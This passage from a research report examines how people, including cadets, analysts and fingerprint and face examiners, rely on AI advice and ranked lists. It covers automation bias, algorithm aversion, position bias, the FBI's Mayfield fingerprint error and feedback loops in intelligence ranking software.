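Seeing the AI's estimate helped people who had to judge every case, but they still did no better than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI gave the best results, almost entirely because people got the cases where they could improve on the AI. Also showing them the AI's estimate added 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance.

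Participants gave the AI too little weight when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information, rather than distrust of the AI. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Feedback after every answer did not correct this. That is some evidence against what Berger and colleagues hoped, although these participants had no explanations from the AI.

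The experiment suggests that a good ranking may help an agency mainly by determining what its analysts read, and that showing the score beside each item may add little. This inference is tentative because the participants were not analysts, and judging a statement true or false is much simpler than making an assessment. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a better one would give high-confidence answers for more of the statements.

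The rule for dividing the cases would fail badly if an agency adopted it unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues counted every mistake equally, and about 65% of their statements were true. When only one message in 5,000 is relevant, a calibrated system will give nearly every message a probability far below a third, so an agency following the rule would dismiss almost all of them unread.

Their method allows for other goals, and an agency would have to decide how many wasted readings it would accept to avoid missing one relevant message. If it would accept 1,000, an analyst should open any message with more than about a 0.1% chance of being relevant.

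## How much do people in security work rely on machine advice?

A well-chosen threshold helps little if analysts ignore the list or believe everything on it. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often working analysts make either mistake. A search of research papers posted since June 2025 found no experiment on working analysts and ranked data, though agencies may have run some in secret. In the closest experiment, future US Army officers identifying aircraft followed an AI's wrong advice about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for civilians of similar age and education.

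### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The aircraft task comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China, Russia and the UK. Participants used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to judge whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They practised on five aircraft and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, and part of it was hidden.

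In most rounds, a "team member" then gave a second opinion, and the participant could keep their first answer or switch. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described in the instructions as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that how often people switched after AI advice varied with their AI background, a score that combines what they know about AI, how much they have heard about it and whether they have used it. People with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

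The AI had more influence than these rates suggest. An aircraft could only be friendly or hostile, and the advice was right about half the time, so it contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. If people switched only when the AI disagreed with them, the 25% peak means they switched in about half of all disagreements.

Switching to follow the advice isn't necessarily automation bias, though. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Somebody who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training, and the participants had no way to know that this adviser was no better than chance. They also took some account of their own ability. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who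 got them all right.

Better evidence that experience with AI helps comes from how often people were right to change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly during practice and then changed an answer on an algorithm's advice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the changes corrected a mistake and half introduced one. Among those with the most, nearly 70% corrected a mistake. The people with the most background seem to have been choosing when to follow the advice, not just following it less often.

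The right-hand end of the curve is based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and three-quarters had a background score below about 0.31 out of 1. Horowitz and Kahn also compared people who already differed in experience and did not train anybody, so the experiment can't establish the effect of training. If the curve did describe that effect, a short introductory course on AI could make analysts rely on it more, before longer experience improved their judgment of when to rely on it.

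Describing the AI as having had "extensive testing and training" raised the rate at which people switched after its advice by only about 1.7 percentage points. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI in general, and small among those whose trust was below the median.

### Cadets against the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. All the cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations. The researchers invited 529 and gave those who took part a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

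To count mistakes, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against what they saw.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

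The percentages in the second row are low because they count all trials, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. If about half of the trials had wrong advice, the cadets made 20 mistakes in 258 opportunities, or 7.8%, and the public made 143 in 796, or 18.0%. The estimates in the bottom row are close to these. They come from a regression limited to trials with wrong advice, which also adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. They are more useful than the second row to an agency that wants to know how often a false link will get past the person checking it.

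Kahn and colleagues label the third row "algorithm aversion". They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that West Point's training had not reduced this reluctance. That conclusion is doubtful, because the totals are almost exactly what one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the AI merely agreed with the participant. In that case about half the advice was right, and both groups "rejected" the right advice roughly nine times in ten. A more likely explanation is that most people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so the 44% and 45% are weak evidence of how common aversion is.

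The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people switched at all. The rates are 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in its tables but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text, with no explanation of the difference. Cadets switched less in both sets, but neither set is reliable enough to quote as the rate at which soldiers defer to advice.

More encouragingly, the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. According to the figures in the text, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described extensive testing and in 4.6% when the adviser was still in testing. The public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The adviser described as well tested was in fact no more accurate, but the cadets couldn't have known that, so it was sensible to give it more weight.

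The cadets' attitudes to AI were similarly mixed. They were more likely than the public to agree that it has many beneficial uses. But slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while in the public sample agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

Kahn and colleagues think military education explains the cadets' better judgement, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and people who recognise the aircraft are harder to talk out of the right answer. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. The two groups also took the test three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and chatbots became part of everyday life in between. The civilians came from nine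 countries, while the cadets all came from one academy. The cadets' low error rate is also based on only 20 mistakes.

The result doesn't carry over easily to an analyst with a ranked list. The cadets judged one picture at a time, with the evidence in front of them and a few seconds to decide. The AI gave an opinion on every aircraft it showed them, so they could not make omission errors, such as missing an aircraft because the software had left it out. Its advice was also wrong about half the time, more often than a good ranker's would be. A 2016 review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst whose ranker has been consistently right may therefore be less watchful than the cadets were.

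Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own judgement.

### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets have little experience of command. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military will draw its generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. In October 2023 he asked each officer to imagine a large war in which the army adopts a new AI system, and to rate their trust in nine versions of it. The versions varied randomly in features such as purpose, precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died.

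Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Average trust was 0.68 when the AI collected intelligence, significantly higher than when it carried out strikes. Trust was 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. Officers trusted systems in which people and the machine shared control (0.68) more than fully autonomous systems (0.59) or those that people operated entirely by hand. A high number of civilian deaths reduced trust the most, to 0.47. Officers did not care much whether China or France had adopted the same system.

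These results suggest that senior officers would be fairly comfortable with software that ranks intelligence and leaves the assessment to a person. But they were rating a description of a system, and saw no output they could accept or reject. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That would be algorithm aversion if the officer acted on it, but on a busy day the same person might accept the top ten items on a list without checking them. Lushenko found that officers gave the same answer 87% of the time when he repeated a scenario, so the ratings seem to reflect settled opinions, though it is unknown how closely those opinions match behaviour.

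### Checking the machine's answers

Analysts who review proposed links can find the answer in the records, but it takes some effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 online workers in the US on a task of this kind. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to say whether the figure above each table was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them themselves to control the errors.

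Each worker was judged on the last seven tables, four of which contained a wrong figure. The workers were right about two-thirds of the time, but their accuracy depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistaken digit, about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. Someone checking links between records might likewise notice that two birth dates differ, but miss that a shared "surname" is a title that thousands of unrelated men use.

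Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This small extra effort made them accept more of the AI's figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Before adjustment, it was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for other differences between the two groups. An agency that makes analysts write a reason for rejecting a link, but not for accepting one, could expect them to accept more links as well.

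Other changes had no clear effect. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers did not improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues expected first impressions to last, but it didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Many workers may not have noticed the early errors, and so had no reason to trust the AI less. An analyst who learns from an angry colleague that a link was false might react more strongly.

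The workers' attitude to AI did matter. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. The sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, and Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. But more than half of the figures were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject them, so the result is weak grounds for agencies to pick sceptics to check links.

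Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of false links but rejects 10% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% of false links and rejects 5% of correct ones.

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if four in seven links are false | 84% | 75% |
| Accuracy if one in 20 is false | 90% | 93% |
| False links accepted per 1,000, if one in 20 is false | 10 | 20 |
| Correct links rejected per 1,000, if one in 20 is false | 95 | 48 |

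With software this accurate, the enthusiast makes fewer mistakes. The agency may still prefer the sceptic, because false links tend to do more damage than missed ones. But the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so a survey of attitudes can't settle it.

Online workers may also be a poor guide to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on AI that explains its output, and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it had used workers from Amazon's online marketplace, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on something outside their normal work. When experts did a task from their own job, three studies found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found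 none. (These groups add up to one more study than the review's own total, so the counts are approximate.)

The review suggests that people check advice properly when they have a reason to. That is plausible, but experts are also better at their own tasks, as the cadets were, and may need the machine's advice less. Studies of experts also tend to be small, so they can easily miss a real bias. An analyst who has already looked at hundreds of routine links that week may have no more incentive to check the next one carefully than an online worker would.

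People can also rely on a machine in the wrong cases even when their average reliance looks sensible. In three Dutch experiments published in 2022, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. But in one of the experiments, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The effect did not appear when the researchers tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm, which may have made officials more careful. An analyst could similarly accept a weak link that supports a favourite theory and demand proof of a strong one that contradicts it, and counting the links the analyst accepts would not reveal this.

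### What intelligence professionals report

Evidence from intelligence professionals comes from their own accounts of events at work. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked people in US intelligence to describe an occasion when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. They used the critical incident technique, in which an interviewer asks about a particular event instead of general opinions. According to *Trustable AI*, an early account of the project on the naval affairs site CIMSEC, they wanted to study decisions under real conditions, with missing information and little time. They set out to test possible influences on trust, including false alarms and the fear that AI would take people's jobs.

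In a follow-up, *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) re-examined the 30 incidents and found 27 cases where trust depended on what other people did with the system. In ten of them, trust rose or fell depending on whether intended users or subject experts had helped develop the system. One participant said the developers knew the mathematics but not what the users were trying to achieve.

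Seven more cases concerned the people who prepared the system's data. One participant complained that inexperienced analysts had labelled the training examples, and that the system did not let them answer "I don't know" or say how confident they were. This is a sound reason to distrust a ranker, since a model trained on careless labels will reproduce their errors. But the evidence is indirect, because a ranker can work well despite some bad labels. The direct test is how often its top items are relevant, and analysts seldom have that figure. People in UK intelligence analysis asked Dstl's researchers, among other things, "How do I know whether this AI is any good?"

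Some participants trusted the AI more after someone else reached the same conclusion without it. One had asked another intelligence unit, which confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area. In another incident, analysts elsewhere insisted that an output must be wrong, but it turned out to be right. Agreement from a second unit adds little if both units are working from the same intercept.

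A few of the incidents describe over-reliance, always by someone other than the participant reporting it. Two participants said that colleagues had come to depend on the AI and no longer knew enough to notice when it was failing. One said the specialists "aren't able to pick out errors". Both came to trust the system less because they could no longer count on the people around them to catch its mistakes.

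Another participant's team needed a month or longer to work out an answer that the AI produced sooner. By the time the team finished, others had already "latched on" to the AI's figure, which was wrong, and the team had to ask them to tell their bosses it was wrong. Experiments that test only the person using the AI would miss this problem, because it was the analysts' readers who relied on the AI too much.

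The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the government's top-level intelligence assessments, and GCHQ commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The study examined how to tell senior officials that AI had helped to produce a piece of intelligence, and drew on seven months of research across UK assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments. It doesn't measure how much weight officials give to such intelligence.

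One of Dorton's incidents also shows why omission errors are hard to study. When something went unreported, the participant couldn't tell whether the AI had failed to detect it, which would be a software fault, or had flagged it to a person who ignored the flag, which might be algorithm aversion.

These accounts are valuable because they come from people who used AI in real intelligence work, but they can't show how common each problem is, since people remember striking events better than routine use. Someone who lost trust may also have been right to lose it. Dorton adds that some of his cases may be about poor performance rather than trust in other people. The interviews also took place before chatbots were widely used, so the systems involved were probably very different from those agencies are now installing.

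### When managers decide

MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, cites Dorton and Harper, among others, to argue that people will refuse or work around an AI tool they don't trust, however well it performs. But analysts can't always choose whether to use AI. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, reported that managers of analysts had banned generative AI or severely limited it, often to narrow uses such as summarising documents. One reason was doubt that it could add much to the work of highly trained experts.

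If the machine is good, an analyst under such a ban relies on it too little, whatever their opinion of it. By April 2026 the CIA was planning to put AI into all of its analysts' software, so the policy at one large agency has clearly changed. There is no public information on how far its analysts' habits have changed.

Managers can also cause people to rely too much on machine advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is responsible for the bad results, which are not evidence of individual bias. The same would be true of an analyst who has to clear 200 proposed links in a morning and accepts nearly all of them. *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021) also treats management, collaboration and accountability as central problems, alongside the transparency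 of the algorithms, and an experiment on individual volunteers leaves out most of these organisational factors.

CREST's trial of TIDE is so far the closest thing to a test of how much people rely on ranked intelligence, but CREST did not report what participants did when the software ranked an important report low or a useless one high.

A single team of ten would be too small to test that on analysts, though a large agency could probably manage it. An agency comparing two groups, such as new and experienced analysts, would need each group to judge about 180 wrong suggestions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the cadets and the public (8% against 18%). Twenty analysts per group could judge nine each if every judgement were independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the agency would need more analysts or more suggestions.

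## Does an item's place in the list change the analyst's judgement?

Position bias means giving an item more attention or credence because it is higher in a list. Suppose the software ranks the shipping agent's email 3rd for one analyst and 90th for another. The second analyst may never open it, while the first may open it and also take its high rank as a sign that it matters. What an analyst read just before the email may also affect how they understand it. An agency needs to know which of these effects is occurring, because getting analysts to read further down the list would solve only the problem of unopened items.

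### Which items people open

Designers have long known that users click more on items near the top of a list, even when later ones are just as relevant, as *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* notes. In a simple model of this, the chance that a person opens an item is the chance that they look at its rank, multiplied by the item's apparent relevance, which is the chance that they would open it once they had seen its title or summary.

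Suppose an analyst always looks at the top of the list but looks at the 20th place only 30% of the time.

| Apparent relevance | Place | Chance of looking | Chance of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Top | 100% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 20th | 30% | 18% |
| 0.6 | Top | 100% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 20th | 30% | 9% |

When the weaker item is at the top, the analyst opens it more often than the better one. The analyst would open the better item as often only if it were at a rank they view at least half the time. Counting clicks would therefore favour the wrong item, which matters if those clicks are used to train the next ranking. Dividing the better item's 18% open rate by 30%, the share of the time that analysts look that far down, recovers the true figure of 0.6, but only if somebody has measured that share.

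The model assumes that rank affects only whether analysts look at an item. If a high rank also makes an item seem more relevant, the 0.3 item might seem like a 0.4 item at the top, and the analyst would open it 40% of the time. We can't tell from click counts whether this has happened or the item's relevance is actually 0.4.

Experiments can separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its relevance by changing the order. In a study of Google searches published in 2007, Bing Pan and colleagues tracked students' eyes and reversed the order of some results. The students still favoured links near the top, even when their descriptions fitted the question less well. Pan and colleagues took this as a sign that the students trusted Google's ranking. But web searchers usually want one good answer quickly, and a professional who has to account for a decision might read more carefully.

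### When rank is good evidence

Trusting a ranking is often sensible. In the earlier example of a million messages, one in 5,000 was relevant overall, but 12% of the ranking's top 1,000 were. An analyst who knows only that a message is in the top 1,000 should think it far more likely to be relevant than one picked at random, and should open it sooner.

The danger comes after the analyst opens the email, when they may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software ranked it highly because it contains the furnace's trade name, the name of a certain port and an invoice, a combination 1,000 times as common in relevant messages as in irrelevant ones. This raises the odds that the email is relevant from 1:4,999 to 1,000:4,999, a probability of about 17%. The high rank already reflects this evidence. If the analyst starts from 17% because of the rank, then notices the same three features while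 reading and multiplies the odds by 1,000 again, they will wrongly put the probability at 99.5%.

After an analyst has read an email, its rank can still be informative if the software used information that the analyst can't see in the email, such as a match between the sender's phone number and a customs declaration. The rank can also help if the software is better at assessing the email, for instance because the analyst reads its language badly. An analyst can also safely combine the rank with evidence that the software never had, such as an agent's report about the buyer. But analysts can tell which of these cases applies only if they know what the rank was based on.

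### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

The closest experiment on professionals comes from fingerprint work. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software compares it with the prints in a database and lists the most similar ones, best first. An examiner then compares the top candidates with the crime-scene print by eye, usually the first 10 to 20, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023). The examiner decides whether each candidate is a match, is not a match, or can't be judged either way because the comparison is inconclusive.

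Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave 23 working examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework, an average of 160 each. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons, or about 15 per list. Some lists included the matching print, which the researchers moved to one of four positions, from first to last, regardless of the rank the software had given it.

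The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it, either by deciding that it came from someone else or by calling it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top, even when the true match was further down the same list. The scores the software gave the matching prints had no effect.

Unopened items can't explain this, because the examiners compared prints throughout the lists. They may have treated rank as evidence. In ordinary casework most matches are at the top of the list, so expecting to find the match there is usually right. The experiment removed this link between rank and matches, but the examiners may still have relied on it.

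But if examiners were relying on the computer's opinion, the scores would presumably influence them too. Perhaps they looked harder at the first few prints. The effect of position was associated with shorter comparison times, and *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes the study as finding that examiners spent longer on whichever print came first. An agency would need to know which explanation is right, because telling examiners how accurate the ranking is might correct a mistaken belief about it but wouldn't help people who are tired by the twelfth print.

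Even when an analyst has good reason to expect a match at the top of the list, that expectation causes a problem if somebody later treats the analyst's judgement and the ranking as separate evidence. A court may hear that the computer ranked a suspect first and that an expert independently identified the same person. If the expert expected a match because of the ranking, the court is counting some of the computer's evidence twice.

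The study had only 23 examiners, so it provides little evidence of how much individuals differ. It is also well over a decade old. Its main strength is that the examiners were doing their own job with the kind of material they handle every day, which isn't true of most experiments on trust in machines.

### How the FBI picked out Brandon Mayfield

The FBI's mistake in tying the lawyer Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid train bombings also began with a ranked list, as the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General describes in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

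On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent out images of the fingerprints on the bag. At the FBI, the examiner Terry Green marked the features of one print and ran it against three databases, which covered people arrested for crimes, civilians such as government employees, and suspected terrorists. Each search produced up to 20 candidates with scores but no names.

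Green found no match among the civilians or the suspected terrorists. On the list from the criminal database, he settled on the fourth candidate, Mayfield's left index finger. Police had taken the print in 1985, when they arrested Mayfield as a teenager on a charge that was later dropped. Green then followed the laboratory's usual practice and did not compare the rest of the list.

A second examiner confirmed the match, knowing that a colleague had already identified the print, and a unit chief agreed. On 13 April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident", and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield. On 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court also matched the print to him. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released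 Mayfield the next day.

Daoud's prints were not in the database that Green searched. The software lists the most similar prints it can find, whether or not the right one is there, and the FBI held the prints of more than 47 million people. If one finger in 100 million were similar enough to fool an examiner, 47 million people with ten fingers each would have nearly five such fingers. The true rate is unknown, and the Office of the Inspector General found no systematic study of it.

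The print from Madrid and Mayfield's print did agree closely on about ten points. After that, the examiners' study of Mayfield's clear print led them to "find" features in the blurred Madrid print that were visible only in his, and they eventually believed that at least 15 points agreed. The inspectors call this circular reasoning. The examiners also explained away differences. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match, so they decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person.

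It is less clear that the ranking misled them. Some outside experts who reviewed the case for the FBI thought it had, and one wrote that the computer's suggestion had contributed to a "mind-set" of identification. The Office of the Inspector General rejected this. Mayfield was only fourth on the list. Green had also run at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match, and all three FBI examiners knew that most searches find nobody.

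These are good reasons to think Green was not deferring to the computer's order, but they don't show that he allowed for the size of the search. An examiner can ignore the ranks and scores and still be too impressed by a resemblance that the software found by searching millions of prints.

The order also determined which candidates Green examined, since he stopped at the fourth. This made no difference to finding Daoud, who was not on the list. If the true match had been ninth, Green would have missed it.

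### Faces on a list

Police also use ranked lists for face recognition. The software usually produces a list of candidates, most likely first, for an officer or analyst to review, according to an expert statement published by NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers. The New York police system listed 200 or more candidates. Each agency decides whether its staff also see a score. This may be a percentage, or a whole number such as 535 with no stated maximum, which an officer can hardly weigh correctly.

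Choosing from these lists is very difficult. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on real photographs from Australian passport applications. For each applicant, software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the weakest candidate with an older photograph of the applicant, taken nearly ten years earlier on average for adults. Students had to find the applicant or say that nobody matched, and were right for only 45% of adult applicants.

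White and colleagues shuffled the candidates returned by face recognition software, so their results measure the difficulty of the task, not the effect of position. Passport officers who used the software at work, with an average of eight years in the job, did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. In a US government test on police photographs, the same software had put the right face in its top eight about 90% of the time. People who can tell so little from the faces themselves have reason to use the rank if they can see it.

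Stewart and Kukucka tested whether scores influence this choice. They showed members of the US public a surveillance image of a robber with three candidates, and analysed the answers of the 149 people who had not guessed the study's purpose. The first candidate always had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, the next 90 and the last 84, but the researchers assigned the faces to these places at random. All three candidates were presumably innocent.

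| | Score 98, shown first | Score 90, shown second | Score 84, shown third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.21 | 3.58 | 3.20 |
| People who chose this face as the robber | 38 | 35 | 37 |

People rated the same faces as looking more like the robber when they came first with a high score, but were no more likely to pick them. Stewart and Kukucka attribute the higher ratings to the scores, but the highest score always went with first place, so either could have caused the difference. The lack of a difference in picks isn't strong evidence that scores and position are harmless, because with 110 people choosing a face, the top candidate's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 43%.

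The participants may also have paid little attention, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen. Still, like the fingerprint study, the experiment did not find that scores changed people's final decisions.

Biographical details had a stronger effect. In a second task, each candidate came with a random piece of background. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 43 chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, 22 chose the man said to have been in prison at the time of the robbery, and 19 chose the former coastguard. The man in prison could not have done it, so some people evidently noticed the word "prison" but not the date. An analyst who sees a candidate's file before comparing the faces could make the same mistake, wherever the candidate appears on the list.

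The newest experiment copies the system used by the Italian police, which always returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage for each. Unlike Green, operators are supposed to look at all 50 before deciding. Their superiors sometimes tell them to disregard the percentages. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) showed 180 untrained people a face for five seconds, then asked them to find it in a list of 50. The faces appeared one at a time, four at a time or in a larger group, which the paper gives as eight in one place and six in another. Some participants saw no percentages, some saw percentages, and some saw percentages but were told to ignore them.

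When the right face was not on the list, people who saw the larger groups made fewer false identifications than those who saw one or four faces at a time. They also compared faces side by side less often. Among people who saw the larger groups, those who made more of these comparisons tended to make more false identifications when the right face was on the list, perhaps because people who were already unsure did more checking. Everyone had at most three and a half minutes per list, or about four seconds per face, so the layout may have mattered partly because it determined how much time people spent turning pages.

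It is still unclear how neighbouring candidates affect each other. Naser and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that compared choosing among ten faces with judging a single face. When the right person was absent, the false identification rates were 23% with ten faces and 22% with one in the first experiment, but 37% and 15% in the second. Even the larger gap may have nothing to do with seeing the faces together, because ten faces give people ten chances to make a false identification.

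These face experiments support the idea that what surrounds a face affects how people see it, but they don't replicate Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint result, because none of them gave different people the same candidates in different orders with everything else unchanged. Stewart and Kukucka cite research in which longer lists made people less accurate, so real police lists may be harder to use than the short ones in most experiments.

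### From matches to intelligence reports

The effect most likely to carry over to intelligence is that analysts don't open items low on the list, because this happens whenever there are more items than they have time to read. A fingerprint examiner who compares 20 candidates can finish the list, and so can an Italian police operator with 50. An analyst with 3,000 results can't, and no single result justifies stopping the way a match would, since many of the reports may be relevant to some degree. The analyst stops when time runs out, so the ranking largely determines which reports go unread.

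It is less certain whether rank also changes how analysts judge a report they have read. A report's relevance depends on what the analyst is trying to find out, whereas a fingerprint either came from a particular finger or didn't. Stewart and Kukucka point to several studies in which irrelevant information influenced difficult or ambiguous judgements more than easy ones. That suggests rank would affect analysts at least as much as fingerprint examiners, mainly on borderline reports. A message that names the buyer of the furnace is plainly important at any rank, but one about an unexplained delay at the port could seem significant at number 2 and trivial at number 150.

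There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect among analysts. An examiner has to give a verdict on each print, while an analyst can keep a doubtful report in mind and see whether anything else supports it. An error at that stage also does less harm, because treating an irrelevant report as relevant usually wastes an hour, while a mistaken fingerprint match can put someone in jail. And the examiners had learned from experience that the match is usually at the top, whereas an analyst whose top 1,000 messages are 88% irrelevant learns not to expect much from a high rank.

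Reading order is the hardest effect to judge, because in intelligence work one report often should change how the analyst reads the next. An email about "the oven" means little until the analyst sees another message in which the same buyer uses that word for the furnace. The Mayfield examiners made a different kind of inference, and a mistaken one, because Mayfield's own fingerprint could not change which ridges were in the print on the bag. An analyst would make a similar mistake if an early report convinced them that the shipping agent was a smuggler and they then read his ordinary emails about freight as coded messages.

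Professionals are open to this kind of influence. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own previous judgements of the same prints after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. However, the researchers supplied that information separately, and it was more striking than most intelligence reports. To test reading order, an agency could give two groups of analysts the same 30 reports in different orders and make sure everyone read them all. Both groups would have the same evidence, so any consistent difference between their final assessments would be due to the order.

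Even an analyst who judges every report fairly can reach a distorted assessment if the ranking keeps presenting the same subject. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* draws a comparison with the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, citing Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst. Pillar compares the possible threats to a field of rocks, too many for the agencies to turn over. When policymakers kept asking about certain rocks, the agencies produced so much reporting on them that whatever lay underneath seemed a bigger part of the problem than it was. A ranking could have the same effect without political pressure. If 50 of the top 60 items concern the shipping agent only because his emails contain the right words, the analyst may wrongly conclude that he is the programme's main supplier.

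## What happens to the items the machine ranks low?

In the missile case, nobody opened the message that scored 0.69, although it named the furnace's buyer, and the agency has no record of that as a mistake. Analysts tend to notice commission errors, where the software ranks a useless item high, in ordinary work because they open the item and see that it is useless. In an omission error, the software ranks a valuable item low and nobody reads it, so the error stays hidden unless something else reveals it, such as a missile test that no analyst expected. Even then, somebody has to search the old data to find out whether it contained a warning.

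This difference can distort how an agency adjusts its software. Analysts who open 60 items and find 50 of them irrelevant will complain about the 50. If a manager responds by raising the threshold, everyone will see precision improve, but recall may fall unnoticed because nobody is measuring it.

### Clicks, beliefs and collection

Items that start low can also sink further. In *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, describes how this could happen through a feedback loop, in which analysts' reactions to one ranking train the next.

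Suppose the agency trains its ranker on clicks. The shipping agent's emails start near the top because they contain the right words. Analysts open them, partly because they are at the top, and the software counts the clicks as a sign of relevance and ranks similar emails higher the next day. After weeks of reading mostly about the agent, the analysts come to believe he is central to the programme, so they open anything with his name on it. They then ask for his phone records, which give the software more items about him to rank.

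Stray considers the loop through collection slower than the one through clicks but perhaps more consequential, because it changes what information the agency has. If nobody collects on a rival supplier, his messages never enter the system, and even someone who read everything in it would not find him. If the agent really is the main supplier, the software has learned something useful, but the loop would work in much the same way if he were not.

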